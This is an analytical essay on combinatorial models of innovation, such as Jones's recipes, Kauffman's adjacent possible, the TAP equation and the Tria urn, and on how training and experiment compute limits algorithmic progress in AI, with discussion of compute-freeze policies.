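Patent law changed in the 1980s, so Jones also looked at "breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Their annual number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century. Between 1950 and 2002, the number grew 3.9% a year, or 2.0% excluding computers and electronics. Academic publications have grown by 3.3–4.4% a year since 1970, depending on the database.

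These counts weakly favour many small improvements over a few large ones. Researchers have reasons to publish and patent that have little to do with how many real advances they make. The series for breakthrough patents was also roughly flat from 1950 to 1980, while the economy kept growing. Jones himself says no solid measure of innovation exists.

Jones cites research by Akcigit, Kerr and Nicholas, who found that the share of US patents with a new combination of existing technologies rose from 50% in the nineteenth century to more than 75% in recent decades. This is weaker evidence for recombination than it seems, because almost any invention counts as a combination if the categories are broad enough.

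*Innovation through Recombination* (Teng, 2025) avoided this problem by studying anti-allergic drugs, which chemists can break down into standard building blocks called functional groups. Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of new drugs combined groups that earlier drugs had already used, while 13% introduced a new group, a share that fell over time. Among drugs that reached clinical trials, those with a new group were more valuable, judging by stock prices and later citations.

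Teng then fitted a growth model to the data. In the model, removing recombination cuts growth by 80% in the short run and to zero in the long run, because new groups become ever harder to find. The drug counts are direct evidence that recombination is common and that new ingredients are getting scarcer. The growth figures are model estimates for a single class of drugs, in a field where chemists deliberately search by rearranging known structures.

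### Who tests all the recipes?

Jones's model includes the generous assumption that evaluating all the recipes a new ingredient adds takes the same effort however many there are, apart from any general change in research productivity. The 11th ingredient adds 1,024 recipes, and the 21st adds more than a million. At one second per recipe, researchers would need 35,000 years to evaluate every recipe made from forty ingredients.

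If every recipe instead took the same effort to try, even exponentially growing effort would produce only exponentially many draws. With a thin tail, growth would become very slow, as it does without combinations. The essay on psychohistory points out this conflict with Weitzman's model, in which researchers must spend resources on each pair they investigate.

Jones replies that people can discard bad combinations quickly and need time only for the good ones. Chess grandmasters face an exploding number of possible continuations, yet they often choose the same move as a computer that searches billions of positions per second. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that useless combinations never occur to an inventor. In the simplest case of Jones's model, the number of recipes that improve on the current best grows only in proportion to the number of researchers, so each researcher has a constant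 number to examine closely. Jones also notes that research teams and the number of technologies combined in each patent have grown, which may mean that good recipes are getting harder to evaluate.

The chess analogy shows that good judgement can replace a lot of search. But grandmasters developed their judgement by playing thousands of games under fixed rules, with a clear result each time. An inventor who combines ideas that nobody has combined before gets much less practice.

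### Predicting which combinations will work

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2017), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, make the quality of this judgement a variable. In their model, each researcher can draw on only part of the world's knowledge. If M is the total stock, a researcher has access to M^φ pieces of it, where φ (phi) lies between 0 and 1, so the accessible share shrinks as knowledge grows. These pieces can form Z = 2^(M^φ) combinations, and a researcher's discoveries are proportional to

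(Z^θ − 1)/θ.

The exponent θ (theta) measures how well researchers turn possible combinations into discoveries. It depends on what nature allows and on how well researchers can predict which combinations are worth trying. As θ approaches 0, the expression becomes ln Z, the same logarithm as in Jones's model, and doubling the accessible knowledge from 20 pieces to 40 doubles the number of discoveries. If θ is 0.1, the same doubling multiplies discoveries by 5, and doubling again to 80 pieces multiplies them by a further factor of 17.

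Such growth would soon explode, so Agrawal and colleagues assume that θ falls towards zero as knowledge accumulates. They argue that the number of combinations will eventually overwhelm any method of discovery. The model then becomes Jones's 1995 equation with β = 1 − φ. They also show that if θ stays even slightly above zero, the growth rate eventually rises without bound. The long-run prediction therefore depends on an assumption they chose partly to avoid unbounded growth rates.

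The argument for the assumption is that there are so many possible combinations. Just 266 ideas have about 10⁸⁰ combinations, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, so examining every one is impossible. But prediction could still work if combinations follow patterns, because a good predictor could then skip nearly all of them. Nobody has measured whether such patterns become less useful as knowledge grows.

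In the model, AI could help in two ways. Tools that find relevant papers or data give researchers access to more knowledge, which raises φ and therefore the long-run growth rate. If φ rose from 0.5 to 0.6, that rate would go from 2 to 2.5 times the growth rate of the number of researchers (assuming researchers do not duplicate one another's work). Tools that predict useful combinations, such as Atomwise's software for finding drug molecules, raise θ. They speed up discovery for a time, but the long-run rate stays the same because θ is assumed to return to zero.

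Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, examine how researchers use predictions to choose which combinations to test. Better predictions make success more likely and searches shorter, but these gains may not appear without considerable investment in testing.

For example, suppose that 1,000 out of a million possible combinations work and a laboratory can test 100 a month. Testing at random, it will find one that works about every ten months. Now suppose that an AI system ranks all the combinations and places half of the working ones in the top 1%. That group contains 10,000 combinations, of which 500 work, so by testing only from it the laboratory will find about five a month, 50 times as many with the same number of tests. A perfect ranking would bring another 20-fold improvement, to 100 a month. After that, only more tests would help, and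 in AI research those tests are largely experiments that need compute.

The value of prediction also differs between fields. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) contrast biology, which has plenty of data, with physics, where observations that contradict existing theory are scarce. They also find that AI is better at helping with design, as the protein-structure program AlphaFold does, than at coming up with research questions.

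### Worthless, overlapping and conflicting combinations

When Paul Romer presented early calculations of the number of possible combinations, the economist George Akerlof reportedly objected that most of them were like chicken ice cream. In Jones's model, bad combinations matter less than this objection suggests. If only one in 1,000 of N possible recipes is any good, the best quality falls from ln N to ln(N/1,000), a loss of 6.9. Ten more ingredients make up for that loss, whether researchers started with 20 or 200.

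The objection becomes serious if the share of good recipes shrinks as the number of ingredients grows. If the share halved with every new ingredient, the number of good recipes would never increase, and progress would stop even though the number of combinations kept growing rapidly. The essay gives a reason to expect some decline: ideas that are already large combinations of other ideas may be harder to combine. The size of the decline in practice is unknown.

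A second objection is that Jones treats the quality of every recipe as an independent draw, although recipes that share many ingredients should be similar in quality. He acknowledges this and expects his results to hold if the similarity fades quickly as recipes share fewer ingredients, but he does not model it. At the opposite extreme, each ingredient might contribute a fixed amount whatever else is in the recipe. Researchers could then test ten ingredients one at a time, instead of testing all 1,024 combinations, and keep those that helped. Further progress would come from finding new ingredients, since combining them would produce no surprises.

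Ingredients can also duplicate one another. Suppose one training method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3 and another a gain of 2. If they address different weaknesses, the two together have a gain of 6. If they address the same weakness, the second may add nothing, leaving the gain at 3. A long list of successful methods can therefore overstate the gain from using all of them.

Outright conflicts between ingredients are more damaging to large recipes. If 5% of all pairs of ingredients are incompatible, a recipe with 10 ingredients contains 45 pairs and has about a 10% chance of having no conflicts. A recipe with 20 ingredients contains 190 pairs and has about a 1 in 17,000 chance. The number of workable recipes still rises with each compatible ingredient, but much more slowly than 2^n. A field with many conflicts would therefore get little of the growth that Jones derives from the full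 number of combinations, unless researchers could redesign the ingredients to fit together.

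## The adjacent possible: ideas that need earlier ideas first

In Jones's model, researchers can try any recipe as soon as its ingredients exist, but many real ideas also depend on intermediate steps. The biologist Stuart Kauffman coined the term "adjacent possible" for things one step away from what already exists, and first applied it to chemistry. *The dynamics of higher-order novelties* (2023) quotes his 1996 definition, which covers molecules that do not exist yet but are "one reaction step away from the actual". Once such a molecule forms, it can take part in reactions that were impossible before, which bring more molecules within reach.

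Learning to talk works in a similar way. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's Laws are Determined by the Expansion* gives the example of a baby, whose first word may be "mama" but will not be "serendipity". A new idea may also depend on equipment. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2014), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, point out that nobody could have shared videos online when connections carried 14.4 kilobits per second.

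Suppose idea D requires C, and C requires A and B. Researchers who have only A and B cannot find D until someone finds C, however many researchers there are. A long chain of such steps therefore takes a minimum amount of time that extra effort cannot reduce. Weitzman's model has these chains because successful pairs join the stock of ideas that can be combined, whereas Jones's model has none because a finished recipe never becomes an ingredient.

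Kauffman also believes that nobody can list the adjacent possible in advance. His example in *Is There a Fourth Law for Non-Ergodic Systems* (Kauffman, 2022) is an engine block, which can serve as a paperweight or crack coconuts with its sharp corners. Nobody could deduce the second use from the first. If he is right, no one could write down the fixed pool from which Kortum's researchers draw. For measured progress, this matters less than whether each discovery unlocks more ideas than it uses up, because a fixed pool in which most ideas are locked until others have been found would yield the same discoveries in the same order.

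### An equation for the number of ideas

Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, turned the notion into an equation to explain the Industrial Revolution. With a term for losses, as in *The TAP equation* (Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues, 2023), it reads

M(t+1) = M(t) × (1 − μ) + Σ α_i × (M(t) choose i).

M(t) is the number of ideas at step t, and μ (mu) is the share that disappears in each step. "M choose i" is the number of ways to pick i ideas out of M, so ten ideas form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The factor α_i is the chance that a particular combination of i ideas yields something new and useful during the step. It usually falls as i rises, because larger combinations are harder to get working. The sum covers combinations of every size up to M. Some versions start it at i = 1, which allows researchers to modify a single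 idea, and others start it at i = 2.

A simple choice, which Hordijk and Kauffman (2022) make in *Emergence of Autocatalytic Sets in a Simple Model of Technological Evolution*, is α_i = α^i. If α is 0.1, a single idea has a 10% chance of leading to a new one, a pair has a 1% chance and a group of three has a 0.1% chance. The binomial theorem states that adding up α^i × (M choose i) from i = 0 to M gives (1 + α)^M. Starting at i = 1 leaves out the first term, which equals 1. If no ideas disappear, the equation becomes

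next M = M + (1 + α)^M − 1.

The table starts with ten ideas and an α of 0.1. The fractions arise because the equation gives averages.

| Step | Ideas | Growth in the step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | – |
| 1 | 11.6 | 16% |
| 2 | 13.6 | 17% |
| 3 | 16.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 20.0 | 23% |
| 5 | 25.7 | 29% |
| 6 | 36.3 | 41% |
| 7 | 67.1 | 85% |
| 8 | 666 | 893% |

The ninth step would bring the total to about 4 × 10²⁷. Changes to single ideas account for 1.0 of the 1.6 new ideas in the first step, but in the eighth step about 570 of the 599 new ideas combine three or more earlier ones.

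With a smaller α, the slow phase lasts much longer. Steel, Hordijk and Kauffman (2019), in *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation*, also started with ten items but set α to 0.01. They calculated that the explosion would come after 242 steps on average, and in simulations that allowed at most four ingredients, it came after about 250. The equation can produce a long period of near-stagnation and then a sudden takeoff without any change in the process, which is why Koppl and colleagues see no need for a special cause of the Industrial Revolution.

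### Why the number becomes infinite

Steel and colleagues have ideas arrive one at a time, at random moments, instead of in batches. When there are n ideas, the average wait for the next one is 1/((1 + α)^n − 1) steps. With an α of 0.1, that is 0.63 steps at ten ideas, 0.17 at 20 and 0.00007 at 100. The waits shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them have a finite total, just as 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on adds up to 1. Starting from ten ideas, the number of ideas becomes infinite after about 5.4 steps on average.

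The table shows only 25.7 ideas at step 5, and the count never reaches infinity, because new ideas cannot produce others until the next step. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) warn in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* against treating the infinity as a forecast, because it comes from making time continuous.

Steel and colleagues prove that combining pairs of ideas alone is enough to produce the explosion, given any fixed chance that a pair succeeds, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of ideas. If researchers could only modify single ideas, growth would be exponential.

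Steady exponential growth can also precede an explosion, though it is no reason to expect one. Cortês and colleagues ran a version of the model in which single ideas produced 1% growth per step and each larger combination had a one-in-a-million chance of success. Growth in the number of ideas was almost perfectly exponential for about 200 steps, then the number exploded with essentially no warning.

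### What could prevent it

Losing ideas at a constant rate does not produce steady growth. In the table's example, ten ideas yield 1.6 new ones in the first step, so a loss of 16% per step would keep the number constant. With a slightly lower loss rate, the number would still explode, and with a slightly higher one it would fall to zero. In one case from Cortês and colleagues, the explosion takes 85 steps without losses and 686 steps with a loss rate only 0.02% below the critical value. When Steel and colleagues ran their random version ten times with losses of 1% per step, seven runs exploded and three died out.

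Ageing is more effective. In *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016), old inventions remain in the total but become less likely to serve as ingredients. Suppose an invention's chance of being an ingredient falls by 0.1% with each later invention. A million inventions then offer only as many opportunities as 1,000 new ones would, and from then on the total grows linearly.

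Slower ageing may not prevent an explosion. If an invention's chance of being an ingredient falls in proportion to age^(−γ), where age again means the number of later inventions, pairs can still cause an explosion as long as γ (gamma) is below 0.5. At a γ of 0.4, the explosion still occurs even though an invention followed by 10,000 others is only 2.5% as likely to be an ingredient as an invention followed by one.

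A more basic problem is that the equation contains no researchers, money or equipment. Koppl and colleagues chose to leave out deliberate research because they regard invention as tinkering that has worked the same way for at least 200,000 years. *Social Physics* (2026) argues that innovation involves more than search, since institutions decide where attention and capital go. Like Jones's model, the equation also ignores most of the work of testing. Sixty-seven ideas have about 10²⁰ combinations, and the equation gives each one a new chance to succeed at every step.

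Cortês and colleagues suggest limiting discovery by the number of inventors, but leave this for future work. Such a limit would have the same effect as Weitzman's limit on processing. If researchers could complete at most 50 new ideas per step, the table would be the same through step 7. The total would be 117 at step 8 and 167 at step 9, instead of 666 and 4 × 10²⁷.

Without a limit of this kind, the equation cannot predict the effect of a compute freeze. Its closest term is P, a factor that multiplies every α_i. Koppl and colleagues say P falls when rulers seize what inventors make. In the model of Steel and colleagues, halving P doubles the average time to the explosion but does not prevent it. A freeze that only lowered P would therefore delay the explosion, but one that also limited how many combinations researchers could test might prevent it.

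### The urn model

Tria and colleagues model the adjacent possible without explosive growth. They imagine an urn of coloured balls, where each colour stands for a word, a song or an idea. At every step, someone draws a ball at random, notes its colour and puts it back with ρ (rho) extra balls of the same colour. If that colour has never been drawn before, the person also adds ν + 1 (nu plus one) balls, each of a new colour. The extra copies make familiar things more likely to recur, and the new colours mean that each novelty makes others possible.

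Let D be the number of different colours drawn in the first t draws. Each novelty uses up one unseen colour and adds ν + 1, so the urn contains about νD unseen colours. If ρ is larger than ν, extra copies of familiar colours eventually make up most of the urn, which then holds about ρt balls. The chance that the next draw is a novelty is therefore about (ν/ρ) × D/t, which leads to

D ∝ t^(ν/ρ).

This is Heaps' law, first observed in texts, where the number of different words grows more slowly than the length of the text. With a ν of 5 and a ρ of 8, ten times as many draws produce only 4.2 times as many different colours, even though every novelty adds six new colours to the urn. If ν is larger than ρ, a constant share of draws are novelties. The number of colours drawn can never grow faster than the number of draws, because each draw reveals at most one new colour. The equation doesn't limit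 discovery by effort in this way.

Tria and colleagues compared the prediction with four large records of human activity.

| Record | What counts as new | Exponent | New items after ten times as many events |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 4,600 books from Project Gutenberg | A word that has not appeared before | 0.45 | 2.8 times as many |
| Listening by 1,000 Last.fm users | A song that is new to the listener | 0.68 | 4.8 times as many |
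| The same | An artist who is new to the listener | 0.56 | 3.6 times as many |
| Wikipedia edits | A contributor's first edit of a page | 0.77 | 5.9 times as many |
| Tags on the bookmarking site del.icio.us | A tag that is new to the site or the user | 0.78 | 6.0 times as many |

If draws stand for research effort and D for algorithmic efficiency, Heaps' law becomes Jones's 1995 equation with λ = 1. The return to research equals the Heaps exponent, and β is 1 divided by that exponent. The exponents in the table give a β between 1.3 and 2.2, so ideas can get harder to find even though each discovery makes several more possible. These exponents come from data on words, songs, web pages and tags, so they aren't evidence about AI.

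Heaps' law is weak evidence for the urn. In the 2013 preprint of their paper, Tria and colleagues acknowledge that random draws from a fixed set of items also produce it if the items' frequencies follow Zipf's law, a common pattern in which a few items are very frequent and most are rare. *Universalities in the Avalanche Dynamics of Novelties and Non-Novelties* (2025) notes that one version of the urn is equivalent to a standard statistical model, the two-parameter Poisson–Dirichlet process. In that version the order of the draws carries no information, so the results look exactly like random draws from a fixed but unknown set of frequencies. Nobody could tell from such data whether the urn had expanded or had contained everything from the start.

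Tria and colleagues therefore also tested whether related items appear close together in time. On Last.fm, for example, listeners who discovered a song often then discovered others by the same artist. Related items were much more clustered in the real records than in shuffled copies. The simple urn cannot produce such clusters, so they added a parameter that makes related colours more likely to follow one another. The clusters fit the idea that one novelty leads to another, but a common cause could also produce them. For example, a chapter about whaling will introduce many new words about ships, although none of those words made the others possible.

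The simple urn also gives early items a permanent advantage. According to *Waves of novelties in the expansion into the adjacent possible*, the model cannot explain how a newer item overtakes an established one. It would therefore poorly describe a field where new designs replace old ones, as the transformer did in language modelling.

### Fitting curves and counting ideas

Koppl and colleagues needed nine parameters to reproduce world economic output from AD 1 to 2015, and they took population from historical estimates instead of predicting it. In their best fits, the world of AD 1 had either 50 or 88 kinds of goods. Steel and colleagues, whose paper shares an author with theirs, estimate that people already had thousands of kinds of tools about 5,000 years ago. So the fitted number is an index chosen to match the output curve rather than a count of actual goods, and the match is weak evidence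 for the mechanism.

Bellina and colleagues choose a different form of the equation for each data set. For example, they use all combinations for milestones in the history of life, but only pairs for world population. Patents did not fit either pattern, because their number has grown exponentially since about 1860. They therefore model patents as combinations of the technology codes that patent offices assign, and the number of codes grew linearly until 1980. In this version, patents never add new codes, so the model resembles Jones's recipes more than Kauffman's idea.

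Forecasts from such curves have been poor. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population with a curve that reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and population growth has been slowing since about 1970. Bellina and colleagues note that the predicted date depends heavily on where the data end. They estimate that a fit made in Charlemagne's time would have predicted infinity about 300 years later, and one made in Napoleon's time about 30 years later.

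As with Weitzman's model, even a correct count of ideas would not measure progress in AI, because a thousand small adjustments to a training method may be worth less than one new network design. Koppl and colleagues assume that doubling the number of goods doubles output from the same labour and capital, and the urn model has no measure of a colour's value.

Ideas also differ in how much depends on them. Hordijk and Kauffman simulated an economy of 1,144 goods in which some goods served as tools for making others. When they removed the production processes one at a time, most removals had little effect, but a few caused almost the whole network to collapse. Those few processes can't be identified from the total number of goods. Likewise, to find out which ideas are indispensable, researchers need to know what each idea was built from.

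## How compute limits which ideas can be found, tested and used

The models described so far either leave compute out or treat it as one kind of research effort. But researchers who have every ingredient of an idea may still make no progress with it because they lack compute. A compute gate is a level of compute below which researchers cannot find an idea, cannot show that it works, or gain nothing by using it.

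Discovery, validation and use are each limited by a different measure of compute. Discovery takes many experiments, so it depends on total experiment compute. Validation takes test runs large enough for the effect to show, so it depends on the largest run researchers can spare for a test. Use depends on the training compute of the final model, because some methods help only at large scale.

An idea can take far less compute to find than to use, as mixture-of-experts models show. These models consist of many sub-networks, only a few of which work on each token, so they can have many more parameters for the same amount of calculation. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trace the idea to 1991 but judge that it helps most in models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. In 1991, developers lacked both the compute and the knowledge of how to spread the sub-networks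 across many chips.

Sanderson and colleagues stress that the benefits of such methods usually grow gradually with scale, although the word "gate" suggests a sharp threshold. Compute also limits discovery gradually, because a laboratory that runs fewer experiments searches more slowly but does not stop.

Discovery and validation also use the same compute budget. A laboratory with 10²⁴ FLOP can run 10,000 experiments of 10²⁰ FLOP each, or 100 experiments of 10²² FLOP each. If the benefits of new ideas are measurable only in the larger runs, the laboratory can test a hundredth as many ideas.

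### How much compute goes to experiments

Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took about a tenth of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The total comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, so it includes projections for the last months of the year. Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs by going through the released models one by one. GPT-4.5 accounts for most of that cost, assuming it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips (Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time) for 90 to 165 days.

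Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending when they listed on the stock market in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share spent on final runs at 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. They had expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, because those companies can learn what works from others. Only MiniMax fits that expectation, and three companies are too few to settle the matter.

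The other 77–90% paid for experiments, but also for synthetic training data and for models that the companies never released. Chips tend to sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the calculation than of the money. Nobody outside the companies knows how much went to small exploratory runs and how much to large tests of ideas that already looked good. The spending therefore shows that finding and testing ideas together cost several times more than the final runs, but not which of the two cost more.

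### What 36 innovations cost to develop

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute for all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and recorded the speed of the hardware. The table gives some examples, with hardware speed converted into the equivalent number of H100 chips.

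| Innovation | Year | Compute for experiments (FLOP) | Hardware (H100 equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10¹⁹ | 0.08 |
| ZeRO (avoids storing the same data on many chips) | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| PTD-P (divides training among chips in several ways at once) | 2021 | Negligible | 480 |
| FlashAttention (computes attention faster) | 2022 | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |
| Chinchilla scaling laws (how to divide compute between model size and data) | 2022 | 1.1 × 10²³ | Unknown |
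| Multi-head latent attention (saves memory in attention) | 2024 | 1.6 × 10²³ | Unknown |
| Multi-token prediction (predicts several tokens at once) | 2024 | 3.9 × 10²³ | Unknown |

Eight H100s running at 40% of peak speed could repeat all the experiments in the transformer paper in about three and a half hours, but they would need almost four years to repeat the experiments on multi-token prediction.

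Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible computation. Most of these perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors did not have to train a model to check that it would still learn. Several still needed many chips for a short time, because a method for coordinating hundreds of chips is hard to test on eight.

Among the other 27, compute per innovation grew about 2.5x a year (95% interval 1.9x to 3.4x), while hardware speed grew about 2.1x a year. Compute for the largest training runs grew faster, at about 4x a year, so the published experiments shrank relative to the models in which developers eventually used the results. This is some evidence that researchers don't have to test new ideas at a constant fraction of frontier scale.

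Barnett then asked how many of the innovations a cap on compute would have ruled out. A cap equal to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model that took roughly 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The catalogue supports a weaker conclusion. The half that would have survived is mostly older innovations, and all eight from 2024 used more compute than GPT-2. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of the 13 without them, 12 exceeded the GPT-2 limit, so those 12 probably needed more than a handful of chips as well. By Barnett's figures, both caps together would have left only about a third of the list. If the trends continue, half of the innovations that need substantial compute will take more than 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028.

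The figures also leave out failed experiments, unpublished work at the leading companies and later tests at larger scale. Including these would raise the totals. But the figures measure the compute that researchers used, which may be much more than they needed. People with more chips run larger experiments, and the two are correlated in Barnett's data. The figures could be rising because ideas are getting harder to test, or simply because compute was plentiful.

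Finally, the list counts every innovation equally. The transformer passes under both caps, and it was probably worth more than most of the others put together. But researchers limited to GPT-2's compute would have gained much less from it than they did. Barnett's caps test whether researchers could have developed a method, but give little evidence of how much they would have gained from it.

### Seeing that an idea works

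An idea that helps only at large scale may look useless in a small test. Sanderson and colleagues trained small language models with about 50 million and 110 million parameters, adding one method at a time. Two of the methods change attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each token to earlier ones. Sparse attention uses only some of the earlier tokens, and multi-query attention shares some of the stored data to save memory. Both made training the smaller model less efficient, with compute-equivalent gains of 0.52 for sparse attention and 0.67 for multi-query attention, where 1 is break-even. In the larger model, the gains were 0.96 and 0.93.

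Someone who had tested only the smaller model would have had good reason to drop both methods. Still, neither gain reached 1, so the experiment shows only that the methods' disadvantage shrank. The exact numbers deserve little weight, because with either method the larger model reached a slightly lower error than the baseline, which is hard to reconcile with a gain below 1. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility that some methods hurt performance at every scale researchers have tried but would help at a larger one. This is hard to test because it concerns scales researchers haven't tried.

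In a better-documented case, small experiments misled the field about how to divide training compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a rule that put most of the compute into the model. In 2022 the Chinchilla study, which used about 10²³ FLOP, found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The two rules are about equally efficient within the range that Kaplan's group tested, and the difference appears only in larger models.

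Small scale was only part of the problem. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, later researchers also blamed the way Kaplan's group counted parameters and its use of the same warm-up period (the gradual start of training) for models of every size. More careful small experiments might have caught the error with a fraction of the compute. Some ideas may therefore take less compute to validate than their first successful tests used.

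With enough compute, a new method can beat an established one even if it is poorly tuned. Suppose a well-tuned version of the new method would break even with the established one at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and its gain would grow 1.6-fold with every tenfold increase in compute. The gain would be 1.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4.1 at 10²² FLOP. If the first version is clumsy and loses half of that gain, while the established method has had years of tuning, the new method loses at 10²⁰ FLOP, with a gain of 0.8, but wins by a factor of two at 10²² FLOP.

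Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, concludes that more compute reduces the research skill needed to recognise a good idea. It argues that if nobody had discovered the transformer by 2026, even a very bad implementation would now beat the LSTM, the older network design that transformers replaced, perhaps by 100x, compared with 1,000x for a good one. The argument works only for methods whose gains keep growing with compute, and it assumes that someone thinks of trying them.

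### When better algorithms stop helping

A method can pass every test and still bring nothing to a developer who lacks the compute to use it. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme case. Instead of the usual formula C = A × T, they consider

C = min(A, T) × T,

where capability (C) depends on training compute (T) and on whichever is smaller, algorithmic efficiency (A) or T. Better algorithms help as long as A is below T. Above that level they add nothing until compute catches up, so for a given T capability can never exceed T². The table uses arbitrary units.

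| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability (C) | Efficiency an analyst would infer (C / T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

From the second row to the third, researchers improve their algorithms tenfold, but capability does not change. From the third to the fourth, the developer only buys more compute, and capability rises 100-fold.

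The last column shows how this would affect measured algorithmic progress. Suppose A has long been far above T and training compute grows 4x a year. Capability then grows 16x a year. An analyst who uses the standard formula will attribute a factor of 4 to new algorithms, although researchers may not have found any. If compute stopped growing, this apparent progress would stop immediately.

The real relationship is probably less abrupt. Cunningham and colleagues offer the formula as a limiting case, prompted by evidence that the measured gains from algorithms are much larger at frontier scale. Many methods improve training at small scale, which the formula allows only while A is below T. To find out where AI lies between the two formulas, researchers would need to measure how much capability has risen at a fixed training budget, and repeat the measurement for budgets of very different sizes.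 Ho and colleagues describe this test in the appendix to their paper on a combined capability score but leave it for future work.

Inference compute, like training compute, can hold back the use of an idea. Multi-query attention, introduced in 2019, made almost no difference to training speed, but it cut the time a model needed to generate each token from 46 to 3.8 microseconds. Sanderson and colleagues note that developers were slow to adopt it, and that the saving matters more in larger models with longer inputs. The method worked from the start, but its value depended on how much inference people were doing.

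### One pool, or pools that open as compute grows

Forethought contrasts two models of where algorithms come from. In one, researchers draw improvements from a single pool that does not depend on scale. More compute allows more experiments, but larger experiments do not make good ideas easier to find. A method that would bring a gain of 3 today would bring the same gain if someone found it two years later. On this view, past progress depended on how quickly researchers found ideas, regardless of how the size of training runs changed.

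In the other picture, there are many pools, and each opens when compute reaches the level at which its ideas begin to matter. Researchers then explore the pool more thoroughly as more of them get enough compute. Its ideas also become easier to find as experiments get larger, because their advantages grow with scale. A discovery can be more valuable if it comes later, since a method with a gain of 3 at today's scale might have a gain of 100 by the time someone finds it.

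The two models have different implications for a policy some people favour, letting compute grow while holding back algorithmic research. Forethought cites *AI 2040*, a proposal under which the largest training runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while algorithmic progress slowed. This could work if there is a single pool of algorithms and governments can restrict the research. But if new pools open as compute grows, each increase in scale would make the missing algorithms more obvious and add new ones to look for.

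Progress might be slow once compute stopped growing, since no new pools would open. Forethought accepts this possibility because estimates of past progress at constant compute fall once they take scale into account. But it points out that the estimate could also rise. If each pool differs from the last, past progress is a poor guide to the pool researchers would be exploring when growth stopped. A freeze at 10³² FLOP might leave them with far more to find than a freeze at 10²⁷.

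The second argument is more a reason for uncertainty than for optimism. It doesn't imply that later pools are richer than earlier ones, and Forethought's reasons for expecting that are analogies. For example, the human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many things that no other primate can. This analogy supports the claim that scale can bring new abilities much more strongly than the claim that there would be more algorithms to find at the new scale.

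### Would researchers find different methods?

In the picture of successive pools, the link between algorithms and scale comes from the algorithms themselves, but Cunningham and colleagues suggest that it may come from researchers' choices about which methods to look for. Compute was growing fast, so laboratories looked for methods that would work well in next year's larger models. They had little reason to look for methods that would help only at a scale they were about to leave behind, and no reason to look for methods that needed vastly more compute than anyone had. They could not have tested the latter anyway.

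Economists call this directed technical change, meaning that inventors work on whatever current conditions reward. If compute stopped growing, the rewards would change. A laboratory that expected to train models of the same size for ten years would work on getting more out of models of that size, as many academic groups already do. Barnett similarly expects that under strict caps, researchers would run smaller experiments, abandon weak ideas earlier and take more interest in methods that need little compute to develop.

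This objection is important because we can't resolve it from the historical record. Researchers have never worked for years with ample funding but constant compute, so the shortage of large gains at small scale could mean that few exist or that few people looked for them.

DeepSeek's success shows what a laboratory can do with less compute than its rivals, but not what a search for methods that work in small models would find. The company had limited access to advanced chips, and Sanderson and colleagues report that it trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million chip-hours, against 30.8 million for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well or worse. But the two companies used different data and designs, and DeepSeek was still working at a large scale. It used over 10²³ FLOP to develop each of two central methods, multi-head latent attention and its version of mixture of experts.

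A closer match is the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Researchers at METR estimated from interviews with participants that each 1% gain in speed cost about $2,500 in human labour. If that price stayed constant, doubling the speed would cost about $175,000, which is very little for a leading laboratory. People who search at small scale can evidently still find gains. But the price would presumably rise as the search continued, and a trick that speeds up one small model on one fixed task may do little for a frontier model of constant size.

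### Gates and combinations together

Gates can apply to combinations as well as to single ideas. The following model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose researchers know n methods, which form 2^n combinations, and that only a share G(F) of these works at the frontier's training scale, F. The number of open combinations is then

G(F) × 2^n.

A freeze on the size of the largest training run fixes F, and therefore G(F), but n can still grow because researchers can go on finding methods.

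With 20 methods and a G(F) of 0.1%, about 1,049 of the million or so combinations are open. If more compute raised G(F) to 1%, ten times as many would be open. Each new method doubles the number of open combinations, so three or four new methods would have about the same effect as the extra compute. On these assumptions, a freeze in compute deprives researchers of a one-time increase that they can soon match by adding methods.

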